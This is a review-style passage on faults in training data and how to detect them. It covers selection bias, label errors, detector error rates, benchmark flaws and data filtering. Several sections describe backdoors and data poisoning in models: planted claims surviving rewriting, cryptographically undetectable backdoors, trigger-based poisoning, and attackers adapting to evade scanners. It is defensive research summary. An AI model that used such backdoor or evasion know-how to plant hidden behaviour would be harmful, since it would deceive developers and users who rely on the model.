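Developers who train on generated data often produce more examples than they need and keep the best. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du et al., 2026) shows that this can make the model worse if they judge quality against a skewed sample of real data. For instance, a hospital that treats mostly elderly patients might reject realistic generated records of younger ones.

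The effect is easiest to see with a bell curve. Suppose developers keep all earlier data, including the real values, and in each round add a new batch of the same size. They select only generated values close to some target, which here is the mean. Let s be the variance of the selected values as a share of the variance V of the existing data. Before round t there are t batches, so afterwards the variance is

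V × (t + s)/(t + 1)

Without selection, s is 1 and the variance stays the same, apart from chance errors. If the developers keep only the quarter of values nearest the mean, s is about 0.03, and the variance falls to 10% of its original level after 10 rounds and 1.2% after 100. Keeping the old data therefore no longer prevents collapse. Qiao and colleagues prove more generally that, even if the target differs from the original mean, the mean moves to the target and the variance falls to zero.

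They also tested selection with image generators, using real pictures divided unevenly among ten organisations. On CIFAR-10, selecting generated pictures close to the centre of a skewed reference set reduced variety. After ten rounds, the pictures scored 0.35 for coverage of the real variety, compared with 0.48 for random selection. Using a reference built from all ten organisations' data raised the score to 0.58, without the organisations exchanging pictures.

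The harm did not occur on every dataset. On celebrity faces, the method that scored 0.35 on CIFAR-10 scored 0.46, compared with 0.28 for random selection. The researchers left the original training pictures out of the accumulated data, so this experiment does not test how much keeping them would have helped.

#### Stereotypes in a model's own text

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied how a gender gap changes when a model trains repeatedly on its own writing. They used 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions, and a model with half a billion parameters. In each round, the model completed biographies from their opening words and then trained on the results. They tested how well it recognised the professions of men and women in real biographies, and combined the differences between the sexes into one index.

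Training on the human biographies raised the index from 10.3 to 13.2. Training on synthetic text raised it further, to 15.8 after one round and 19.4 after five. The model's score on a general-knowledge test barely changed in the first round, but fell from 42% to 32% over all five.

Proskurina and colleagues call this "fairness collapse" and argue that bias can grow before ordinary measures reveal a problem. The first round supports that claim. Their perplexity evidence is weaker because they measured perplexity on each round's own training text. It improved from 16.1 to 10.6, but this may only mean that the model's writing was easier to predict than human writing.

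The gap grew and then narrowed when the model instead wrote new biographies from a few human examples. The index reached 18.8 in the second round and returned to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the knowledge score was 24.6%, about the same as guessing on four-option questions. The gap may have narrowed partly because the model had become worse at the task for everyone.

#### Model-made labels and discarded inputs

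Training on clean labels may not correct a model if developers have already used faulty labels to choose its inputs. In Zhang and Chen's gene experiment, a final model trained on real labels still made larger errors if model-made labels had determined its inputs. Developers would have to reselect the inputs as well as retrain the model to fix this.

#### Planted text in synthetic data

In Graf and colleagues' test, about two thirds of planted claims survived rewriting. This is direct evidence that planted text can get into synthetic data, which is the first step towards affecting a model's behaviour.

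The effect of later rounds is conjecture, but rewriting could either multiply planted claims or remove most of them, depending on how developers use it. If a developer made five separate rewrites of each page and two thirds of them kept the claim, one planted page would become more than three. If each rewrite instead replaced the previous version, and the same share of claims survived every time, about 30% would remain after three rounds.

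A backdoor would probably spread less easily than an opinion, because a model writing ordinary text rarely encounters the trigger and so rarely produces the planted behaviour. It is not known whether a backdoor could still spread through subliminal learning.

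## Which of these faults can be detected, and with what evidence?

Developers can rarely find faults in training data by examining the data alone. They need something to compare it with, such as new inputs from where the model is used or correct answers from experts. Which faults they can detect depends on which of these they have.

### Unlabelled cases from use

The inputs to a deployed model are usually easy to collect, though they come without the right answers. Comparing them with the training inputs can reveal covariate shift. For a single variable such as age, developers can use a two-sample test, which calculates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur if both sets came from the same distribution.

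With many inputs, developers can train a classifier to tell training cases from cases in use, as they do to calculate importance weights, and measure its accuracy on an equal mix of cases it has not seen. If both sets have the same distribution, the classifier can beat 50% only by luck. In the earlier hospital example, 90% of the training patients were under 65, but only 50% of the patients the model was used on were. A classifier that labels patients under 65 "training" and the rest "use" would correctly label 90% of the training patients and 50% of the others, for an accuracy of 70%. On 1,000 held-out patients, chance would rarely move the accuracy more than 3 points from 50%, so 70% is strong evidence of a shift.

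Tests without labels are prone to false alarms, according to *Request-and-Reverify* (2018), because noise is hard to distinguish from real change. A developer who tests 100 unchanged inputs separately at the usual 5% level should expect about five false alarms. With very large samples, the tests also detect differences too small to matter. Even a large covariate shift may do no harm, as in the earlier smoking-ban example.

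No test on unlabelled inputs can detect concept shift if the mix of inputs stays the same. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that uses customers' age and recent website visits to predict who will leave a company. Suppose 20% of the customers who rarely visit the site leave each year, and then a competitor cuts its prices and the share rises to 60%, while everyone's age and browsing habits stay the same. The unlabelled records have the same distribution P(x) before and after, so any calculation on them gives the same result apart from chance, however many records are collected. This includes the model's predictions and its confidence in them, which depend only on x.

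*Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that methods without labels rely on the assumption that inputs and answers often change together. For example, the pandemic that made the Michigan sepsis model unreliable also changed the mix of patients. But inputs and answers don't always change together, so an alarm about the inputs is a good reason to collect labels, while the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the model still works.

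### Trusted labels

#### Detecting a change in the right answers

To detect concept shift, developers need correct answers for recent cases, but they may not need many. If a model's error rate has risen from 10% to 15%, about 250 randomly chosen cases give an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Waiting for the answers is often a bigger obstacle than collecting enough of them. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and *Request-and-Reverify* calls it over-optimistic to assume that correct answers are available immediately.

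Some methods save effort by labelling only the cases that look most informative. *Time to Retrain?* warns that the criteria for choosing those cases are vulnerable to changes in the data or the model. Random sampling avoids this weakness but uses more labels.

#### Finding wrong labels in the training set

Experts can estimate what fraction of training labels are wrong by checking a random sample. If they find 24 errors in 300 examples, the error rate is about 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 11%. To find the individual errors among a million examples, developers need an automatic method to choose which labels to check.

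One way to find wrong labels is to train a model on part of the data and look at the probabilities it gives to the recorded labels in the rest. If the label is "cat" and the model gives "dog" a probability of 97%, the picture is worth checking. Like the training methods that discount examples with a high loss, this works poorly when the input misled the annotator, as with the damaged 4 that looks like a 9.

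Influence-based methods instead estimate how much each example changed the model. The direct way is to remove one example, retrain and compare the results, but for n examples this takes n + 1 rounds of training. A method called TracIn approximates the answer from a single round. In each training step that includes an example, the example's effect on its own loss is approximately

(η/b) × ‖∇L‖²

where η is the step size, b is the number of examples in the batch and ∇L is the gradient of the example's loss. The sum over all steps is called self-influence. It tends to be high for a wrong label, because similar examples with correct labels keep pulling the model away from it.

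Myrtakis and colleagues compared self-influence with three other influence-based signals on three image datasets and three tabular ones. Self-influence was best at finding uniformly random label errors. It did worse when fewer labels were wrong, and much worse when the errors affected only one class.

Some decline at low error rates is expected, just as a positive test is less reliable when a disease is rare. If a method flags 80% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones, 77% of its flags are correct when 30% of the labels are wrong, but only about 7% are when 1% are wrong. The experiment was also easier than real use, because the researchers knew how many labels they had changed and set the threshold to match.

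None of the signals reliably found examples that did not belong in the dataset. In one test, Myrtakis and colleagues added pictures of clothing to a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles. The network learned to put the clothing in its assigned class with 100% accuracy, yet no signal separated those pictures from the rest. This may be because a group of similar examples with a consistent label is easy to learn and conflicts with nothing else. The planted examples of a backdoor are often just as consistent, though the study did not cover deliberate attacks.

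These methods also cannot show that a label is a proxy, as cost was in the health-care case. Obermeyer and colleagues found that fault because they also had diagnoses and laboratory measurements.

### Observation from outside a decision loop

The records alone cannot reveal a decision loop. In the earlier policing example, the police ended up with 151 recorded crimes in district A and 50 in B because their patrol went only to A. Patrolling both districts equally would have produced similar totals if A really had three times as much crime. A log of the visits would distinguish the two cases, but it would not show how much crime B had. To find that out, the police need either a source that does not depend on the patrols, such as a survey of victims, or some randomly assigned patrols, which would also help repair the fault.

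If the share rises with each round of retraining, that is a warning sign of a feedback loop but not proof of one, since crime in A might really be growing.

Developers can test whether a model's predictions change the outcomes by randomising whether anyone acts on them. In the lending example, higher interest rates raised one group's default rate from 60% to 63%. A bank could charge a random half of that group the standard rate and compare the two halves' default rates. It would need about 4,100 borrowers in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, and about nine times as many to detect a 1-point difference. If a feedback loop builds up slowly, its early effects may therefore be too small for a trial to detect.

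### Known error rates for a text detector

Programs that detect generated text make mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages they flag is not the share that models wrote. Flagged pages consist of generated pages that the detector catches and human pages that it flags by mistake:

flagged = true-positive rate × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives

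prevalence = (flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

If a detector flags 30% of pages, catches 90% of generated ones and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, the estimated share of generated pages is (0.30 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 29%. This is close to the 30% flagged because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If only 2% of pages were generated, the same detector would flag 6.7%, more than three times the true share.

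#### When the error rates vary

The correction works only if the error rates apply to the pages in question. Visokay and colleagues, who used a more elaborate version of it to estimate the amount of AI text on the web, found that error rates differed widely between kinds of page. They had set their main detector to flag 1% of human text in benchmark collections. On web pages from before 2022, when almost no text came from language models, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language.

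The detector catches about 72% of generated English text. Applying the English error rates to mixed-language pages written entirely by people would put the share of generated text at (0.285 − 0.045)/(0.72 − 0.045), or 36%, when the true share is zero.

Outside English, the detector's main problem is that it misses generated text, catching only 36.3% of it. If 20% of non-English pages were generated and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the human-written ones, it would flag 11.3% of all non-English pages. Correcting that figure using the English detection rate of 72% would give an estimate of 9% generated, less than half the true share.

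False alarms also cluster by website, which suggests that a site's template sometimes triggers the detector. Checking a thousand pages from one site may therefore reveal little about the error rate elsewhere.

Old pages are good for measuring false alarms because they come from the same web as the new ones. To check that the flags on old pages were mistakes, Visokay and colleagues ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 old pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that their main detector had flagged.

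There is no similar archive for measuring how much generated text a detector misses. Researchers have to use labelled samples, and the measured detection rate depends on which samples they use. The main detector's developers had trained it on data closely related to one of the available benchmarks. Including that benchmark would have raised the measured detection rate for fully generated English text from about 72% to 90% and lowered the estimated prevalence by roughly a fifth. The labelled samples in other languages came from 2023 models, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages the samples did not cover. Text from newer models may be harder to detect.

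#### From a share to a single page

An estimate of the overall share of generated pages can be accurate even when many of the individual flags are wrong. If a detector catches 90% of generated pages and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, 88% of the pages it flags are generated when 29% of all pages are, but only 27% when 2% of all pages are. A mistake about one document can also have serious consequences for its author. Visokay and colleagues mention that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the organisers had announced no conclusion when the researchers wrote.

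Developers can test whole batches of text for machine-generated content instead of judging single documents. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) measures how varied a corpus's vocabulary is, how often rare word sequences occur and how much three small language models disagree about its predictability. It then calculates how far these measurements are from those of human text written before language models became common. A simple threshold produced about four times as many false alarms as intended on legal, medical and programming text, which is naturally repetitive. Calibrating separately for each field brought the rate close to the target. The experiments were small and assumed that nobody was trying to evade detection.

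### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A held-out test set almost never contains a backdoor's trigger. If the trigger occurs in one natural input in a million, a test set of 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including it. Even if it did, one wrong answer would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train its loan classifier. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on its own held-out data and finds nothing wrong. But the company has a secret method for getting any application approved by changing a few digits, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and could sell this to applicants.

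#### What the undetectability theorem proves

Goldwasser and colleagues prove two results about such a dishonest trainer. In the first, the buyer can send inputs to the model but cannot look inside it. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature, a code that is easy to verify but practically impossible to forge without a secret key. An input with a valid signature gets the answer the trainer wants, and every other input gets the original model's answer. To find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, the buyer would have to forge a signature. The method works for any model if secure digital signatures exist, a standard assumption in cryptography.

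The second result applies when the buyer has the complete model and its training data. The trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm but tampers with the random numbers that training starts from. No efficient method can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one unless it can also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features, where the assumed hard problem concerns lattices, and networks with a single hidden layer of random features, where it concerns hidden cliques in random graphs.

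Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk of a backdoor. Their proof supports this for a buyer who can only query the model. They did not prove that a backdoor in the deep networks behind modern chatbots would stay hidden from a buyer who can also inspect the weights. Neither of their methods plants the backdoor through training data, and they suspect that data poisoning would usually leave detectable traces.

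#### Why planted data are different

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the cryptographic barrier does not extend to a common kind of poisoning. In this kind, an attacker chooses a rule for which inputs count as triggers, and the rule affects training only through the labels of m examples. If training succeeds, the model responds differently to triggers than to other inputs, so it has learned the rule from those m examples. A defender with m similar labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot plant a rule this way if it is too hard for any efficient method to learn from examples.

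Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger depended on whether the number in a secret position was above a threshold. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

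The theorem covers reconstructing a trigger rule from examples, not detecting that a backdoor exists. A defender who has never seen a trigger has no examples to learn from. In another experiment, an existing search tool supplied candidate triggers. These were enough when up to eight phrases had to appear together, but the approach mostly failed with ten. The experiment also gave the tool the backdoor's output, which a real defender might not know.

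### How current defences perform

#### Filtering the data

Developers can look for planted examples before training. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is based on the observation that planted examples must reinforce one another to have an effect. An attacker can make each caption plausible for its picture, but repeating a phrase across very different pictures leaves a pattern. The filter checks whether similar pictures have similar captions, how often phrases recur, and whether a caption fits its picture better once a phrase is removed. It then discards examples that rank as suspicious on several measures. Developers can use it without knowing how many examples are planted.

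Across 19 attack configurations, the filter removed on average 98.4% of planted examples and 5.4% of clean ones, compared with 46.9% and 23.0% for the best competing filter. In models trained on the filtered data, the measured effect of the attack was at most 1% in 13 configurations and at most 10% in 17.

Removing most of the planted examples did not always stop the attack. In one configuration, the filter caught 91% of them, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. In a separate test of that attack, removing every planted example lowered the success rate to 1.55%.

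In one attack, the filter also missed the planted examples at all four tested shares below 5%. This is a serious limitation, because Souly and colleagues' 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their largest model's training data. The two experiments used different kinds of data, so this does not prove that the filter would fail on web text. When the data contained no planted examples, the filter still removed 5% to 10% of single-source collections and 20% of a mixed one. Attackers who knew how the filter worked could sometimes evade it, although this weakened some of their attacks.

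#### Scanning the trained model

Other methods examine a finished model. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner has the model write freely, since it may repeat planted text it has memorised, and then searches the output for possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 models poisoned to produce fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%.

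The scanner depends on the model reproducing the planted text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor about Harry Potter and found that only one of 512 passages the model wrote freely was related to it. Comparing the suspect model's internal activity with that of another model made the passage stand out, but this requires a suitable second model.

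Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched the parameters of small language models for backdoor triggers without running the models. The method correctly identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had prepared for it, and those backdoors still worked. A high detection rate on known attacks may therefore not last once attackers can study the scanner.

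The share of a scanner's alarms that are correct also depends on how common backdoors are. *TokenScanner* (2026) reports a method for checking small add-ons to image generators, which people often download from strangers. The method detected 96.6% of the backdoored add-ons and wrongly flagged 11% of the clean ones. If 1% of the add-ons on a website had a backdoor, only about 8% of the method's alarms would be correct. Tests of scanners often use very different proportions. For instance, about half of the models were backdoored in evaluations described in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

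### When the test is faulty too

Most of these checks compare a model or dataset with answers assumed to be correct, but those answers can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming ability, contains 500 problems from real open-source projects. A model writes a solution, and automatic tests check whether it works. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024 but announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it no longer trusted the results.

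OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model repeatedly failed, and 59.4% of them were flawed, according to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026). Correct solutions could fail because some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the instructions (35.5% of the audited problems) and others checked for unrelated features (18.8%).

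There are about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If their tests rejected every correct solution that did not match the hidden details, a perfect programmer who had never seen the original fixes would score about 84%. But the audit also found that several companies' models could reproduce those fixes exactly, which suggests that the models were trained on them. Flawed tests lower a model's score and leaked solutions raise it, so one can't tell from the score alone how good the model is.

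OpenAI audited only problems that a model had failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to all 500. Tests that accept faulty code would more often be among the problems the model had passed, which this audit did not include.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that benchmark in a similar way. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. To know whether a score reflects ability, developers need to check the test problems by hand and keep some of them private.

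### What each kind of evidence can reveal

The table lists the evidence that developers need for each fault and what they could still miss.

| Mechanism | Evidence needed | What stays invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed mix of inputs | Unlabelled cases from use | Differences in traits that nobody recorded, and whether the model's answers are still right |
| Ageing that changes the right answers | Correct answers for a random sample of recent cases | Changes since those answers became available |
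| Random wrong labels | Expert checks, guided by confidence or influence | Some individual errors, especially when few labels are wrong |
| Wrong labels that fit misleading inputs | Expert checks of a random sample, with a better view of the case | Errors that the experts share |
| Proxy labels | A separate measure of what the developers want to predict | Anything that the separate measure also misses |
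| Feedback from decisions | A log of decisions, plus randomised or outside observation | Outcomes for cases that nobody observes |
| Text written by models | A detector with error rates measured on similar pages | Which individual pages are generated, and text from newer models that the detector misses |
| Planted examples in a dataset | Patterns shared by many examples | Planted examples that are too few or too well disguised |
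| Backdoor from planted data | The model's parameters, and ideally examples of the trigger | Triggers of a kind that the scanner does not look for |
| Backdoor from a dishonest trainer | Verified control over the training process, including its random numbers | Under the theorem's assumptions, the backdoor itself, if the buyer has only the finished model |
| Faulty benchmark | Manual review of problems the model passed as well as those it failed | Leaked solutions that the model does not repeat word for word |

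## Should training data ever differ from reality on purpose?

A faithful sample of the target population is useful because a model's average loss on new cases drawn the same way estimates its loss in use, but such a sample isn't always the best training set. Developers can label or process only a limited number of examples, and a different mix may teach the model more. They may also want a model that does not imitate everything people write.

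### Oversampling rare cases

Oversampling means giving a rare class a larger share of the training data than it has where the model is used. Suppose 2% of a hospital's patients have a disease, and its experts have time to review 10,000 records. A random sample would contain about 200 sick patients. If the hospital can find more in its archives, it could use 5,000 sick and 5,000 healthy patients instead. If half of all sick patients have a certain symptom, an estimate of that share would typically be off by 3.5 percentage points with 200 cases and 0.7 with 5,000. For healthy patients, the error of a similar estimate would rise only from 0.5 to 0.7 points.

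Including each of the 200 cases 49 times would also balance the data, but it would add no information about the disease. It has the same effect on the total loss as weighting each case by 49, and Byrd and Lipton found that such weights can lose their influence on large neural networks. Developers can also generate artificial cases. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2002 paper by Chawla and colleagues as an early example.

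A model trained on the balanced data will overestimate how likely new patients are to be sick, so developers have to correct its probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient is sick equal P(x | sick)/P(x | healthy) times the ratio of sick to healthy patients. Oversampling changes only that ratio. If π is the share of sick patients, the correction is

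odds in use = model's odds × [π_use/(1 − π_use)] / [π_train/(1 − π_train)]

The correction factor here is (0.02/0.98)/(0.5/0.5), or 0.0204. A prediction of 90% has odds of 9. Multiplying by the factor gives odds of 0.184, or a probability of about 16%. This matches the precision in the earlier worked example, which had the same shares. The hospital could instead leave the predictions alone and change its threshold. If it wants to scan patients whose true risk exceeds 25%, it should scan those for whom the model predicts more than 94%.

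The formula requires the true share of sick patients. If that share is 4% instead of 2%, the 90% prediction should become 27%. The extra cases must also resemble the sick patients the model will see in use. If the archive contains mostly advanced tumours, the correction will not help the model recognise early ones.

### Selecting web text

Language model developers rarely want a faithful sample of the web, because it contains spam and garbled pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a common way to filter it. Developers train a classifier to tell a small set of good documents from a large crawl, score every crawled document and keep the highest-scoring fraction. In effect, this method also filters the good set, because it gives more influence to the good documents that look least like the crawl.

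Filtering training data often improves model performance. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens of filtered text did better on eight tasks than models trained on a random sample of the same web datasets. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens. Models trained on FineWeb pages rated 4 or 5 for educational value averaged 11.8 across 12 benchmarks, compared with 8.8 for pages rated 0 or 1. This compares the two extremes, so the gain over unfiltered text was probably smaller.

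Strict filters also leave less text. In *FLUX* (2026), rejecting whole documents improved quality but removed 44.8% of the tokens. Deleting individual bad lines kept more text and produced better models.

The benefit of filtering training data may depend on how much computation a developer has. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared several filtered datasets with the unfiltered pool they came from. The pool was the worst choice with little computation and the best with a lot. A likely reason is that developers with little computation can train on only part of the text, so it matters which part they choose. With more computation, they have to repeat the filtered text, while the pool still has unused text.

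### Rewriting web text

Developers can also have a language model rewrite web pages. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Mistral-7B, a larger model, rewrote unfiltered Common Crawl pages as clear prose or as questions and answers, and wrote new textbook chapters on topics from the crawl. The table compares the results with training on the unfiltered crawl alone.

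| Training text | Result |
|---|---|
| One third rewritten, two thirds web | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with larger datasets |
| All rewritten | No faster |
| One third textbook-style, two thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbook-style, one third web | Worse |
| All textbook-style | Much worse |

These results suggest that the most faithful sample doesn't necessarily train the best model. The crawl had word frequencies closer to those of the test texts than any other training set did, yet adding rewritten pages lowered the loss. Filtering alone might have produced part of the gain, because the comparison was with unfiltered text.

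The speed-up is consistent with Dohmatob and colleagues' theory that a fixed share of flawed synthetic data eventually stops a model from improving. The theory compares synthetic examples with real ones from the target population, but the crawl also differed from the test texts. Kang and colleagues' training runs also stopped at 200 billion tokens, which may have been too early to show the effect.

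Niklaus and colleagues compared ways of rewriting high-quality FineWeb pages. The table gives average benchmark scores for the four best formats they designed, with a one-billion-parameter model doing the rewriting.

| Format | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Questions and answers | 13.1 | 14.5 |
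| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

The original pages alone scored 11.8, and DCLM, the best web dataset tested, scored 13.8. Mixing in original text helped every format, but several older ones, including summaries and Wikipedia-style paraphrases, still scored below DCLM. Using a 27-billion-parameter model to write the mathematics problems lowered the score to 14.8. Kang and colleagues similarly found that a 70-billion-parameter rewriter was no better than an 8-billion-parameter one, although the 8-billion-parameter rewriter was better than one with 3 billion.

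Studies disagree about the best share of synthetic text. Kang and colleagues put it at about 30% for rewritten pages, while Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores with 60% to 80%. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 6 billion, but Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated less synthetic text.

The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. Kang and colleagues measured loss on varied text, while Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, some of which include questions about tables or short passages. Training on text in a similar format could raise those scores without making the model better in general, as Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge.

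### Rejecting wrong examples

A verifier is a program or model that checks generated examples and rejects those it judges wrong. Greco and colleagues describe systems that combine fixed rules with judgments by language models. For instance, a rule can check whether a database query is valid, and a language model can judge whether an answer is relevant.

If a share a of the generated answers are correct, and the verifier accepts a share s of correct answers and f of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

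a × s / [a × s + (1 − a) × f]

Suppose a model solves 80% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The verifier then accepts 74% of answers to easy problems and 26% of answers to hard ones. Of the accepted answers, 97% are correct for easy problems and 69% for hard ones. If the model generated equal numbers of answers to easy and hard problems, filtering removes most of the wrong answers, but hard problems now make up only about a quarter of the training data.

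Developers can offset this by generating more problems of the kinds the model finds difficult. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* tested a method that does this, then selects problems on which the model gives several plausible answers. The method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on four reasoning tests from 71.1 to 72.9, compared with 71.5 for a standard generation method and 71.9 for human data. A strong outside model checked the answers for every method, so the differences between the synthetic datasets came from the choice of problems. The gains were small, but they show that correct answers alone do not make a dataset useful.

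A verifier can also be too strict about the wrong things. Niklaus and colleagues examined 1,000 generated mathematics problems from each of two models. Every problem from Qwen 3 had the requested format, but only 68% of those from SmolLM2 had a complete solution. SmolLM2's output still trained better models, which averaged 16.6 across the four formats, compared with 14.5 for Qwen 3. They attribute this to SmolLM2's greater variety, since 115 of Qwen 3's outputs began with identical text. A verifier that checked only the format would have favoured the less useful dataset. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) also cites evidence that models can tolerate low or moderate noise in examples of step-by-step reasoning.

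### Removing or including unwanted text

#### Keeping a model ignorant

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Their strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored harmless ones. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens and tested it on biology questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

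The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. Their general abilities showed no clear decline. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information in a prompt, and answered well when given a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues also added documents with deliberately false biology. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because the models learned enough about the subject, even from false documents, to guess better.

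#### Making toxicity easier to suppress

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did the reverse in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, then trained others on the same text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The table shows how toxic the models' writing was on one test, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
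|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Li and colleagues found that models trained on some toxic text represent toxicity more distinctly, so steering their activations away from toxic writing can have less effect on other concepts. The benefit of steering shrank when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data.

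The comparison under strong steering is somewhat unfair, because the steering damaged the 4chan model's general language ability more than the clean model's. At a similar level of damage, the difference was still large, with the 4chan model scoring 8.2 and the clean one 19.8. The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. With strong steering, attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful prompts for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one, a gap that could be due to chance.

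#### Do the findings conflict?

The two findings are compatible because O'Brien and colleagues tested what a model knows, while Li and colleagues tested how it tends to behave. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, so a model cannot learn them if developers remove those documents. Toxic writing doesn't require such facts, and Li and colleagues' results support this explanation, since the model trained without 4chan text still scored 41.4 for toxicity.

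The explanation remains a hypothesis, because the models differed in size and later training, and neither study varied both kinds of text in the same model. The right choice also depends on who controls the finished model. If a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can switch off the steering, and the model trained on 4chan text is then more toxic than the one trained without it. Switching off steering can't reveal a fact that a model never learned.

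### What makes a departure useful

Deliberately departing from reality is useful if developers know what they changed, measure how it affects the cases they left out, and correct for any harm. Otherwise it can cause the same errors as accidental selection bias. Oversampling is the easiest change to correct for because developers choose each group's new share of the data, and a formula can reverse the effect on the predictions. No such formula exists for filtering or rewriting, so developers need separate tests for whatever they removed or made rarer.

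Average scores can hide these losses. Niklaus and colleagues found that rewriting pages as tables raised the average score but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, to 7.7, compared with 9.3 for DCLM. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that a common rule against garbled pages also discarded technical documents, because formulas contain few ordinary letters. Its developers checked samples of the rejected text and lowered the required share of letters from 80% to 26%. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), quality classifiers may also remove good text in dialect or informal language, so the data can include less writing from people who write that way even as benchmark scores rise.

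Removing dangerous material from training data can also make a model less useful to people who need that material for legitimate work. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their test of harmless biology because it overlapped too much with the text they had removed, so the test cannot show how much a medical researcher would lose. They suggest that companies that control access to a model could let trusted users give it the missing information from a separate database.
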